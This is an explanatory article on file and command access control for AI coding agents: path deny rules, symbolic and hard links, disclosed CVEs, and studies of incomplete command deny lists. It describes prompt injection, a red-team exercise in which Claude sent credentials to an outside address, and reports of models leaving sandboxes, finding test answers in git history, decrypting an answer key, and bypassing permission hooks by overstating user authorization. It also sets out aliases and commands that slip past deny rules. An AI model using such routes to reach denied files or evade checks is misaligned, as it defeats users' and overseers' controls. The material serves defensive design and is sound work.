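# Access control for AI coding agents by file name and by object

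## How a coding agent reaches a file, and what separates a name from an object

Access control determines which users and programs on a computer system may read, change or run which things. An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, test and repair software, usually on a developer's own machine, among the developer's files. People mostly try to keep such an agent away from a file with a written rule, such as "do not read this path" or "do not run that command". Such a rule matches text, but when the operating system opens a file, it acts on a record on the disk, and many different pieces of text can lead to the same record.

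A name is text that refers to something, such as a path, a command or a web address. An object is the thing the system acts on, such as the file that opens. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many of the exploits against coding agents to checks that approve a name before a later step turns it into an object the check never covered. File system designers have dealt with this problem for decades, and it has returned now that access rules must restrict coding agents, a new kind of program.

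### The agent loop and the two routes to a file

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can change things on a computer only through a second program, called the harness, that acts on its output. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. The model answers either in prose or with a tool call, a short structured message equivalent to "read file, path `.env`". The harness checks the call against any rules the user has set, carries it out, and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which proposes the next call. This loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

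*Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's guide for its users, explains that the model requests a tool and the tool does the work. The model therefore never opens a file itself. Commey says the rules for agents also use names because the model outputs names and a person can read them.

The Vermont guide distinguishes two ways Claude Code accesses files. The first is through built-in tools that read, edit, write and search files. These tools run inside the harness's own process, so the harness has the requested path and opens the file itself. The second is through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The harness starts a shell and passes it a line of text. The shell starts other programs, which can start more. Each runs as a separate process and inherits the user identity of the process that started it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, performs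 every file operation on a program's behalf, and it treats all these processes as the user.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The model proposes running the test suite, and the harness receives a short command. The test runner loads the application, which reads the database password from its settings file, as intended. The harness did not open that file, and it has no record of the read unless the password appears in the output.

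Rules in the harness therefore do not cover the second route. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, gives the example of a rule that denies the read tool access to a user's login keys but does not stop a program started by the shell from opening them. The harness can refuse a shell command before it starts, but only based on the command's text.

Claude Code has an optional sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a process and its children. The sandbox covers shell commands and everything they start, but not the built-in read tool. According to the Vermont guide, the most common mistake users make is believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

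According to the same guide, Claude Code has no file restrictions by default. This is deliberate, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says a coding agent has limited usefulness without access to the user's files, shell and network. At launch, Claude Code allowed reads and asked for approval before writes, shell commands and network access, so it could read a secret through the file tool without approval.

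### One file with several names

In this example, a developer named Dana keeps a web shop in the folder `/home/dana/shop`. The folder contains `.env`, a settings file with the password for the shop's database. Dana wants the agent to work on everything except that file. The other names in the example follow those in Commey's illustration of the problem.

On a Unix-like system, a file is an inode, a file system record with a number (say 4817), an owner, permission settings, a size, and the location of the data on the disk. The inode does not contain the file's name. Names are stored in directories, which are little more than tables that pair names with inode numbers. When a program requests `/home/dana/shop/.env`, the kernel starts at the root directory, looks up `home`, then `dana` in that directory, then `shop`, then `.env`, and arrives at inode 4817. Turning a name into an object this way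 is called resolution.

Even without tricks, many paths lead to the same file. A path can start from the root directory or from the program's current working directory, and it can go up a level and come back down. A Mac's file system ignores case by default, so `.ENV` leads to the same file as `.env`, whereas most Linux systems treat `.ENV` as a different name that probably doesn't refer to any file.

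Suppose the folder also contains `config.txt`, a symbolic link. A symbolic link is a small file with its own inode, whose content is another path. The kernel reads that path, here `.env`, and follows it. A symbolic link can point to a directory, another disk, a file outside the project or a path that doesn't exist. In a dangerous example from the UT Austin slides, the path `exports/latest` inside a project folder resolves to a payroll folder elsewhere on the machine.

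`CHANGELOG.txt`, by contrast, is a hard link, a second directory entry that contains the number 4817. Opening it involves no redirection, and neither `.env` nor `CHANGELOG.txt` is the original. The inode stores a count of its directory entries, now two, but no list of them. A program that opens `CHANGELOG.txt` can therefore tell that the file has another name, but would have to search the disk to find it. Commey concludes that name-based rules can't be trusted for such a file.

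A mount gives a whole tree of files new names by attaching it at some directory. Linux can mount a folder that is already visible elsewhere, so if Dana's project also appears under `/work`, every file in it has a second path. Mounting folders is common with agents. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine and mounts the folder the user has chosen.

The last way to hold a file is through a file descriptor, without a name. When a process opens `.env`, the kernel returns a descriptor, a number that identifies the open file within that process. The process then reads and writes through the descriptor and no longer uses the path. A child process can inherit the descriptor and read the file without ever having its path.

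These aliases, or other names for the same object, behave alike until somebody changes the folder. The table covers two ordinary events. In the first, Dana renames `.env` to `settings.old`. In the second, Dana edits `.env` in an editor that, like many, saves by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one.

| Way to the file | What it is | After the rename | After the save |
|---|---|---|---|
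| `.env` | directory entry | leads nowhere | new file |
| `CHANGELOG.txt` | hard link | same file | old file, old password |
| `config.txt` | symbolic link to `.env` | leads nowhere | new file |
| `.ENV` | other spelling, on a Mac | leads nowhere | new file |
| `/work/.env` | path through a mount, on Linux | leads nowhere | new file |
| open descriptor | handle without a name | same file | old file, old password |

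A rename changes directory entries but keeps the same inode, so references to the inode still work, while references to the name `.env` break. If Dana later creates a new `.env`, the symbolic link will work again but lead to the new file. Deleting `.env` would only reduce the link count from two to one, leaving the password on disk and readable through `CHANGELOG.txt`. The file system frees the data only when the count reaches zero and no process has the file open.

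After the save, a rule that Dana had tied to inode 4817 would protect the old file and leave the current one open, so rules about inodes can't simply replace rules about names. Inode numbers are also unique only within one file system, so a program has to compare the device as well as the number. The file system may reuse a deleted file's number for a new file.

Copying a file creates a new object with its own inode. If a program copies `.env` to `backup.txt`, the two files start with the same content, but editing one does not change the other, and the link count on inode 4817 stays the same. This holds even where the file system saves space by letting both files use the same disk blocks until one of them changes. The old aliases still lead to the original, and none leads to the copy. Moving a file to another disk also copies it, then deletes the old name, so a hard link that stays behind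 still leads to the old file.

Copies of a secret arise constantly, mostly without anyone thinking of them as copies. Backups and build tools make them, and so does the version-control program git, which stores the content of every file a developer commits under a name it computes from that content. If Dana committed `.env` by accident and deleted it the next day, the password is still in the project's history. A check that resolves every alias of `.env` does not protect that copy, because it is a different object.

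### Ambient authority and complete mediation

The kernel's own permission check handles Dana's aliases well because the inode stores the file's owner and permission settings. A process that opens `CHANGELOG.txt` is subject to the same settings as one that opens `.env`. (The directories along each path have their own settings, which can block one path but not another.) However, the check cannot distinguish Dana from Dana's agent, because it compares the file's owner with the user the process runs as, and the agent runs as Dana.

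Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program has it because of who runs the program, and can use it on anything the program can name. The test runner needed one settings file, but it could also have opened Dana's login keys, tax returns and photographs, because the request to run the tests did not limit what the process could open. Ambient authority also makes possible the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority on a name somebody else supplied.

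People add text rules in the harness because the kernel's check is too coarse to distinguish the agent from the user. The rules make that distinction at the tool call instead, where only names are available.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, complete mediation, sets the standard for a harness's file rules by requiring the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. A harness that applies its rules to every tool call can still fail this requirement in two ways. It can miss accesses, because one shell command may open thousands of files, and it can misidentify objects, because a path is only a name and can mislead. Either problem can remain after the other is fixed, as when a sandbox covers every process but matches misleading names, or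 a harness resolves names carefully but misses files opened by shell commands.

Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which the kernel lacks when agent and developer share a user account. They were also suspicious of any design that reuses the result of an earlier check to save time. Unix file descriptors do this. Unix checks permission when a process opens a file and does not check the file's permission settings again at each read, so if Dana tightens the settings on `.env` afterwards, a process that already holds a descriptor can keep reading it.

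### Why an agent strains rules that ordinary programs did not

None of this is specific to language models. Developers have run compilers, editors and test runners with full ambient authority for half a century. This has been tolerable because an ordinary program uses a fairly stable set of files that its author chose in advance, so somebody can read the code or watch the program run and write an access rule that covers those files. If the program is denied access, it prints an error and stops, or does whatever its author wrote for that case.

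An agent composes file names as it works, from whatever text it has read. Coding agents read a lot of material that strangers can write to, such as bug reports, documentation and other people's code. An attacker can place text in this material that steers the agent as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Commey points out that an agent steered in this way can create the aliases itself, so a protected file may gain names that didn't exist when the author wrote the rule.

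Training has made models much harder for attackers to steer. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. With 100 attempts, each adapting to the last, the success rate rose to 5 or 6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of injected instructions. The Opus 4.7 rates are good for an assistant but too high for access control, because an attacker who can post a bug report can keep trying with more of them.

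They also leave out the case where the bad instruction comes through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with what looked like routine instructions from a colleague. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt. Anthropic explains that defenses in the model rely on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. In its view, only limits in the environment work in such a case: a boundary that keeps the credentials file out of the agent's reach, and a block on the outgoing traffic.

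The other strain can arise without an attacker. When a harness refuses a tool call, the refusal goes back into the conversation as text, and the loop continues. The model may then propose asking the user, or it may propose another way to get the same information. In Dana's project, say the agent needs the database address and the harness has just refused to open `.env`. The folder listing shows a file named `config.txt`. Almost any programmer would open it next, and a rule that matches only the text `.env` would not stop the agent from doing the same.

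In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are also more resourceful in reaching a goal, often by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Its examples involve its own model, Claude, which has left a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's git history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The answers in the git history are another form of the stray copy in Dana's project.

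When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (checks that a harness runs before a tool call), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. More rarely, the model launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. According to the system card, these behaviors together appeared in under 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rates as a low-severity incident.

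The rates are far higher in tests designed to give the model a reason to leave its sandbox. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did.

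The monitoring figure and the test figures are consistent, because the 0.01% is a share of all completions, and most completions in daily work never run into a refusal or a gap in a fence. The tests come closer to what someone writing a file rule needs to know, which is what an agent does when it has both a reason to open the file and another way to reach it. All of these numbers describe one company's models, and the clear decline from earlier models to recent ones is in misbehavior outside the sandbox.

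Models may also reach outside the sandbox in some cases because they have no clear description of its boundary. O’Rahilly and Kaviani tried several simple measures at deployment, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and these cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. There is much less reason to expect a similar reduction from an agent that is already following an attacker's text.

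## How path deny rules match, and why other names escape them

To keep Claude Code out of her settings file, `.env`, Dana adds `Read(.env)` to the deny rules in the project's settings. The harness refuses any tool call that matches a deny rule, asks the user about a call that matches an ask rule, and lets a call that matches an allow rule through without asking. Each rule is a tool's name followed by a pattern in parentheses. Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 describes in detail how the harness compares these patterns with paths.

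### Patterns and anchors

The patterns use the syntax of `.gitignore`, a file that lists what git should leave out of a project's history. A single asterisk matches any text within one part of a path, and a double asterisk also matches across folder boundaries. The beginning of each pattern determines its anchor, the folder below which it can match.

| Pattern begins with | Anchor |
|---|---|
| `//` | root of the file system |
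| `~/` | the user's home folder |
| `/` | a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule |
| `./` or a plain name | the current folder |

The single slash is easy to get wrong because it marks an absolute path elsewhere on a Unix-like system. If Dana wrote `Read(/secrets/**)` in her personal settings, hoping to cover a folder in each of her projects, the rule would cover only `~/.claude/secrets`. The harness accepts `Write(docs/**)` but never matches an edit against it, because it checks file paths only against Read and Edit rules. A `.claudeignore` file also has no effect.

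A bare file name matches at any depth below the anchor, so `Read(.env)` also covers an `.env` file in a subfolder of the shop. In a deny rule, a pattern that names a single folder, such as `secrets/**`, covers every folder of that name below the current one, but in an allow rule it covers only the one at the top level.

### Which rule wins, and which tools it reaches

The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. More specific rules get no priority, so Dana can't deny a folder and then exempt one file inside it with an allow rule. She can exempt a file by adding a pattern that starts with `!` later in the same deny list, unless an earlier rule blocks the whole folder containing it. A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other. The harness applies a project's deny rules immediately but ignores its allow rules until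 the user has accepted a trust dialog for the folder, because otherwise a stranger's repository could grant the agent permissions on the user's machine.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a similar order, in which deny rules come before the permission mode, hooks, automatic checkers and approval requests. The harness it describes doesn't yet follow this order. Claude Code applies deny rules whatever a hook returns, but it makes an exception for mods, a type of add-on. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no organization-managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

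A Read deny rule also stops the edit and write tools from changing the file, but it doesn't stop the notebook editor. Anthropic promises only a "best-effort attempt" to apply the rule to the search tools, files the user mentions in a prompt, and whatever a connected code editor shares. In the shell, the rule covers the common file commands that the harness recognizes, and files used for input or output redirection. It doesn't cover a shell search through a whole folder, which reads `.env` without naming it, or a script that opens files itself, such as Dana's test runner.

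Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, counted such gaps in one real setup, where a coding agent works on a physics simulation but must not see some of the source files. The permission rules covered three of the fifteen routes by which the files' contents could reach the agent. The sandbox covered seven others, and neither covered the remaining five. Roy inferred most of this classification from the vendor's documentation and tried only two of the routes, on a decoy. The harness refused both. The count helps show where a rule has nothing to match, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would get through.

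### The two-path test

When a requested path goes through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both the path the model wrote and the path of the file it resolves to. A deny rule applies if either path matches, while an allow rule applies only if both match.

Dana's symbolic link, `config.txt`, doesn't match `Read(.env)` by name, but it resolves to `.env`, so the harness refuses a request for it. The harness also checks the requested path, because Dana might have written a deny rule for `config.txt` itself, which the resolved path would never match. An allow rule applies only if both paths match, because a link inside an allowed folder can lead anywhere on the machine.

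The file tools refuse an operation if the harness can't resolve the path, for instance because its links form a loop. When the tools open a file, they also confirm that its path still resolves to the location the harness approved. For `/cd`, which lets a user move the session to another folder, the harness checks every link along the path against the deny rules.

Resolving a name can itself do harm, because looking up a network path may contact another computer and, on Windows, may send it the user's credentials. Since version 2.1.292, the harness has shown its prompt for such reads even when an allow rule matches.

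### What a deny list has to contain

The two-path test catches some aliases and misses others, and a little notation makes it clear which. Let res(n) be the object that the name n leads to, and let D be the set of names that the deny rules match. Then D protects an object o only if

for every name n with res(n) = o, n is in D.

One missing name is enough to expose the object. Nobody can easily check the condition either, because an inode doesn't list its names.

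Now let A be a set of allowed names, with everything else refused. The objects the agent can reach are

res(A) = { res(n) : n is in A }.

Suppose an allow list omits an alias of o, so that the alias lies outside A. The harness refuses access through that alias. If o has another name inside A, the agent can use that one, and the omission is only an inconvenience. If o has no name inside A, it stays secret. Under a deny list, the same omission would expose the file.

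An allow list also depends on all of a file's names, since the file stays secret only if none of them lie in A. But this is much easier to check. Dana can list the files under the allowed folders and compare their device and inode numbers with those of `.env`. To check a deny list, she would have to search every disk and mount for names she doesn't know about.

That check's result can go out of date, because res changes whenever somebody creates, renames or deletes a directory entry. If a program creates a new name inside A that leads to the password file, res(A) then includes the file, even though the rules haven't changed. An allow list therefore depends on controlling who can create names inside it. This is awkward for a coding agent, whose work is largely creating files in the project folder.

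The two-path test fits into the same notation. Write c(n) for the canonical path of n, the path left after links, relative parts and spelling variants have been resolved. The test makes the deny set larger and the allow set smaller:

D′ = { n : n is in D or c(n) is in D }

A′ = { n : n is in A and c(n) is in A }

When Dana denies a file's canonical path, the rule also covers every name that resolves to that path. But hard links and mounts can give a file more than one canonical path, so denying one may not protect the file completely. `.env` and `CHANGELOG.txt` lead to the same inode, but each is its own canonical path, and resolving one never produces the other. An old dispute over AppArmor, a Linux security module that matches paths inside the kernel, centers on the same problem.

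Deny lists also grow quickly in practice. Roy revised one four times over five weeks, and it grew from 14 rules to 586 while protecting the same two paths. Much of the growth came from listing more commands that can read a file, from 10 to 145. The last revision covered no new commands, but added rules for fifteen that Roy had blocked for the protected folder and forgotten to block for the protected file.

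### Dana's rule, name by name

Suppose Dana starts Claude Code in `/home/dana/shop` with one deny rule, `Read(.env)`, and the model calls the read tool with each of the following names.

| Requested name | Requested path matches | Resolved path matches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env`, relative or absolute | yes | yes | refused |
| `config.txt`, a symbolic link | no | yes | refused |
| `CHANGELOG.txt`, a hard link | no | no | rule doesn't apply |
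| `/work/.env`, through a mount | no | no | rule doesn't apply |
| `.ENV`, on a Mac | if matching ignores case | if case is ignored or resolution restores the stored spelling | depends on the harness |
| `backup.txt`, a copy | no | no | rule doesn't apply |

The rule misses the path through the mount because it is anchored to the shop folder, and `/work` is outside that folder. Dana can fix this with `Read(//**/.env)`, which covers every file called `.env` on the machine. No pattern for the name `.env` will match the hard link, `CHANGELOG.txt`. She could deny that name too, but this would work only until somebody made another link.

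In Commey's design, a broker, which is a separate trusted process that opens files for the agent, requires approval before reading any file with more than one hard link. This rule covers `CHANGELOG.txt` regardless of its name, but not the copy, which has a link count of one.

An allow list would suit Dana better if the agent only needs the source code. Claude Code has a setting that makes the file tools block reads outside the session's working folders. With that setting on, Dana starts the session in `/home/dana/shop/src`, so A contains everything under `src`. Every name in the table, including the copy, is now outside A, and she didn't have to think of any of them. But until she adds those locations, the agent can't open the project's notes in the parent folder or reach the source files through `/work/src`.

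A hard link in `src` to the password file would still expose it, because the link's canonical path lies inside A. A symbolic link there would fail the two-path test for allow rules, since it resolves to a path outside A. Anthropic (2026) added a matching setting for writes on October 30, 2026. The read setting also changes when read-only shell commands can reach paths outside A without a prompt, and it keeps attachments from refused paths out of the conversation. Dana still needs the sandbox to restrict every process that the shell starts.

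### Two disclosed failures with symbolic links

Claude Code has twice failed to enforce deny rules on files reached through symbolic links, and both failures are listed in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59829* (October 2025) describes the first. Versions below 1.0.120 did not account for symbolic links when checking deny rules, so the agent could open a denied file through a link that pointed to it. In the notation above, the harness used D where it needed D′.

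Four months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reported that Claude Code before version 2.1.7 "failed to strictly enforce deny rules" when it reached a file through a symbolic link. The example is again a link to a file the user has explicitly denied. Perhaps the first fix missed one of the tools that open files, or a later change undid it; either explanation would fit the two descriptions.

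GitHub, which issued both CVE numbers, rated each flaw 2.3 out of 10, or low. The national database rated the first flaw 6.5, or medium, on an older version of the scale. Much of the disagreement is over the harm from exposing a denied file's contents, which GitHub rated as a low loss of confidentiality and the national database rated as a high one. For Dana, whose denied file holds a database password, the higher rating seems more accurate.

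Anthropic has since made a third repair, so the harness now resolves linked folders in deny rules as well as in requested paths. On a Mac, for example, `/etc` is a symbolic link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a rule denying everything under `/etc` did not block a request that gave the real location, because both the requested path and its resolved form began with `/private/etc`, while the rule began with `/etc`.

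Symbolic links are the best-known alias and among the easiest to detect, because the file system marks them as links. Anthropic still needed at least three repairs to handle them in deny rules. The repairs are weak evidence about how many faults remain, but they suggest that a harness is fragile if each file tool has to apply the test correctly. If every tool opened files through a single function, the mistake could return in fewer places.

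### Other kinds of alias

Some aliases are just different spellings of the same path, such as its relative and absolute forms. A program can convert these to one form by editing the text, as long as it knows the current folder and no symbolic links are involved. On Windows, Claude Code also converts paths to the Unix style before matching them. Commands can be spelled in different ways too. Until November 9, 2026, Claude Code's path checks for the standard copy and move commands did not fully apply when the model called a command by its path instead of its short name.

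Commey's broker ignores letter case when it matches rules, even after resolving the path. If part of the path doesn't exist yet, resolution can't find a stored spelling for it, and another program may later open the new file under a different case. Ignoring case is safe for deny rules, since the worst result is an unnecessary refusal. For an allow rule on a case-sensitive Linux disk, it could allow access to a different file.

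Other names are incomplete when the harness checks them. A shell command may contain a variable, a wildcard or the tilde that stands for the home folder, and the shell fills these in only when the command runs. Claude Code doesn't always try to predict the resulting name. If a command redirects input from a file and names it with a wildcard, or with a relative path after a change of folder, the harness asks the user even when an allow rule covers the path.

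The Linux kernel also provides paths to files that no developer created and that don't show up in a project listing. They are in `/proc`, a folder tree that describes the running processes and whose contents the kernel generates on request. It includes entries that lead to a process's working folder, to the root directory as that process sees it, and to the files it has open. Some of these entries look like symbolic links, but the kernel follows them straight to the object without reading a path, so a checker that treats them as ordinary symbolic links can get the wrong answer.

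### Exclusion files in other products

Docker's agent checks paths against a list of ignored files in two ways, one less reliable than the other. A user lists the files in `.agentsignore`, and the agent's file tools resolve links and relative parts in a path before comparing it with the list. The agent also derives permission rules from the list, but these match the path exactly as the model wrote it. Docker's *Ignoring files* warns that a relative path can avoid matching a derived rule, and that the file tools' own check enforces the list. It also warns that the shell can still read the listed files.

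Administrators can configure content exclusion in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, for a repository or a whole organization. Its patterns ignore case, according to GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*. As of August 2026, GitHub said that exclusions did not apply to symbolic links or to repositories on remote file systems. They also did not work in the agent mode of Copilot Chat in code editors, where the model acts most independently. Copilot's command-line agent did not support them either until September 2, 2026, when GitHub announced support in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*.

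GitHub describes another leak that better path matching wouldn't stop. A code editor may pass Copilot information derived from an excluded file, such as the types of the functions defined there, so Copilot can receive it without opening the file under any name.

The code editor Cursor uses a file called `.cursorignore`. Cursor's *Ignore files* says that the agent can't read the files listed there, but that terminal commands and external tools connected through MCP, a common protocol for giving models tools, may still read them. In *Clarification request*, a May 2026 thread on the company's forum, Cursor's staff explain that the built-in file tools always check the list, and that the sandbox hides the listed files from terminal commands that run inside it. Both layers also stop the agent from editing `.cursorignore` itself.

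The sandbox applies the list only if the project is a git repository. A user found this by testing and reported it in July in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*. Cursor's staff replied that this was expected, because the sandbox has to find the files that match a pattern before it can hide them, and without a repository to mark where the project ends, it might have to search an entire home folder. The user accepted the reason but objected that the sandbox gives no warning when it skips the list, and asked Cursor to prevent the sandbox from starting in that case.

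## Rules that match the text of a command

When an agent uses the shell, the harness gets a line of text to check instead of a file path. Dana can write rules that match this text. She adds `Bash(npm test *)` to her allow rules so that the agent can run the shop's tests without asking, and `Bash(git push *)` to her deny rules to keep it from publishing her code. Bash is a common shell, and npm is a program that installs JavaScript packages and runs a project's scripts. The asterisk matches any text, including spaces, so each rule covers a family of commands.

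### What happens before the comparison

One line can contain several commands, joined by a semicolon or another operator. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits the line and checks each command separately. If it compared the whole line with Dana's allow rule instead, any command could follow the tests and run without a prompt. If any command needs approval, the whole line waits. If any command, even one inside a loop, matches a deny rule, Claude Code refuses the whole line.

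The harness also strips wrappers, which are programs that run another command under some condition, such as a time limit. Dana's allow rule therefore still matches if the agent sets a time limit on the tests. The list of wrappers is fixed and omits programs that prepare a development environment and then run a command inside it. A user who allows one of these programs with a trailing asterisk allows every command the program can run.

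A command may begin by setting variables for the program it starts. Deny rules match regardless of the variables, but allow rules match only if the harness recognizes the variables as safe, since some variables change what a program does. If the command sends its output to a file, the harness checks that file against the edit rules, so permission to run a command doesn't by itself include permission to write its output to a file. When the harness can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

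According to OpenAI's *Rules*, its coding agent Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line is a simple chain of plain words. If the line contains a redirection, variable, wildcard or loop, Codex treats it as one call to the shell. This is cautious for allow rules, because permission for one harmless command can't extend to a script that contains it. But it weakens rules that forbid a command, because they no longer match when the command is inside such a script. Codex's rules govern what may run outside its sandbox, so the sandbox remains as a second barrier.

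Claude Code compares the pattern in a rule with the text of the command the model wrote. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A command that starts the same program in another form may not match. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the command is written.

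### How far the text is from the file

A path leads to a file in one step, resolution, but a command takes several. When the agent runs `npm test` in Dana's project, the shell searches a list of folders for a program called npm. That program looks up "test" in the project's settings and starts a test runner. The test runner loads its own configuration and then the shop's code, which opens `.env`. The command contains neither the name of the file nor the name of the program that opened it because, as Roy writes, "a command names a program and only the open names a file". If somebody changes what "test" means in the project's settings, the same command will do something else, and Dana's rule will still match it.

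Options make the text even harder to interpret, because one option can turn a program that only reads into one that deletes or runs other programs. Anthropic says that patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. Its example is a rule meant to limit a download program to one website. The rule fails to match if an option comes before the address or if the address is stored in a variable. As with paths, a missed match is mostly an inconvenience in an allow rule, but in a deny rule it can let through a command that should be blocked.

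System administrators had the same problem with sudo, a Unix program that lets chosen users run chosen commands as another user. Arch Linux's manual page *SUDOERS(5)* warns that a rule permitting everything except certain programs is "advisory at best", because a program is a file and can have other names or copies. The manual also points out that a wildcard in the arguments can match several words, so a rule meant to permit reading one log file may also permit reading a second, unrelated file.

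sudo has two features that bring its rules closer to the object. An administrator can attach a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's content, to a permitted program, and sudo then refuses to run the program if its content has changed. sudo can also check the further programs that a permitted program starts. Even so, the manual says, it can't restrict which files a shell reads or writes.

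### How incomplete real deny lists are

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 command deny lists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects. They judged each list by what commands do to files. They define an operation as a change in the state of the machine, so two commands whose text is completely different perform the same operation if they leave the same result. The study covers seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner.

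Let P(o) be the set of commands on a machine that can perform operation o, and let L be the set of commands that a list refuses. In set notation, their definitions amount to this:

- L blocks o if at least one command in P(o) is in L.
- L fully blocks o if every command in P(o) is in L.
- L incompletely blocks o if some commands in P(o) are in L and others aren't.

Chen and Lin call a list fragile for an operation if it blocks some of the commands that perform it but not all. They couldn't interview the people who wrote the lists, so they use this definition to infer what the writers intended. They assume that someone who blocks one command for deleting a file wants to prevent the deletion, and that someone whose list blocks no command for an operation doesn't mind it.

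To find P(o), the researchers had a language model read the documentation of the programs on a standard Debian Linux system and propose ways to perform each operation, then ran every proposal in a sandbox. To test reading, they put a random marker in a file and checked whether it appeared in the output. To test deletion, they checked whether the file was gone. They returned failed proposals to the model for up to five repairs. Running the commands filters out mistaken proposals but can't find commands the model never proposed, so the results are a lower bound.

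Of the lists that blocked a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% blocked it only partly, depending on the operation. Lists from projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, did best on four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 such lists. The next table shows how many commands a list would have to add to block each operation fully on the test system.

| Operation | Average | Range across lists |
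|---|---|---|
| Read | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

Reading is the most important operation to block for Dana's password, and it is the hardest to block by listing commands, presumably because so many programs have an ordinary reason to display a file. Closing every gap in the operations a list already blocked took 180 more commands on average and 603 at most. Experience doesn't seem to prevent such gaps either. Anthropic built a list into Claude Code to prevent automatic approval of programs that can run arbitrary code, and Chen and Lin found a gap in it, which they reported to the company.

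They give two root causes, ignorance of a command and the command's versatility. Deny lists are more likely to miss commands that are less popular among Debian users, although popularity made almost no difference for deletion. People who write deny lists may also leave a command off because they need it for something harmless. Commands that can perform several of the seven operations were missed by a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one.

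The evidence for ignorance is stronger than the evidence for versatility. A command that can do several things belongs on more lists, so it has more chances to be missing from one, and the difference doesn't show that rule authors left it out on purpose. Chen and Lin also rejected a third explanation, that authors miss commands whose abilities are hidden, because gaps were much more common among commands whose short help page mentions the operation (40.1%) than among the rest (5.7%). But commands whose help page mentions an operation are also more likely to be able to perform it, so hidden abilities may still explain some of the gaps.

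"Fragile" is also a strict standard. The study assumes an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes, so one command missing from the list is enough for an attack to succeed. A list that counts as fragile may still serve a developer who blocks the usual delete command only to prevent accidents.

### One list over five weeks

Roy's growing deny list shows what happens when somebody keeps repairing such a list in the course of ordinary work.

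| Version | Rules | New command names | Names in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | – | 10 |
| First revision | 488 | 118 | 128 |
| Second revision | 540 | 13 | 141 |
| Third revision | 556 | 4 | 145 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 0 | 145 |

The number of new names falls quickly to zero. This could mean that the list is nearly complete, or that Roy ran out of ideas. The revision history doesn't show which, because it includes only the commands that Roy knew of or came across.

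Chen and Lin's results favor the second interpretation. On their test system, even the best list for blocking reads missed 200 commands that can read files, which is more than Roy's whole list contains. Roy's system is different, and a small container may hold far fewer programs, so we can't use their results to estimate how many commands Roy missed. But the commands that lists miss tend to be little known, which makes them the ones an author is least likely to add from memory. A better test would be to check every program installed in Roy's container, or to have a second person write a list independently and see how many names it adds.

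The fourth revision only took commands already listed for the protected folder and added them for the protected file. They were missing because of a different kind of error. The script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each target, and nothing compared the two lists. Each rule names one command and one target, so the rule language cannot express that both targets need the same protection. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory, which prevents this mistake, but a command can still be left out of the inventory. Even a complete inventory would not help when the project needs a program that can read the files, such as its compiler.

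### Why keep such rules

Most of the damage an agent could do in ordinary work doesn't involve an attacker. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks. An agent that makes such a mistake has no reason to disguise the command, so it writes the usual form, which a deny rule matches.

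*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports on the daily use of a small script that compared every shell command with a set of text patterns. In 74 sessions over about three and a half weeks, the script blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it, and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. The counts don't show how many of these commands would have done harm. The script also missed some forms of a command that discards unsaved work, and it blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command.

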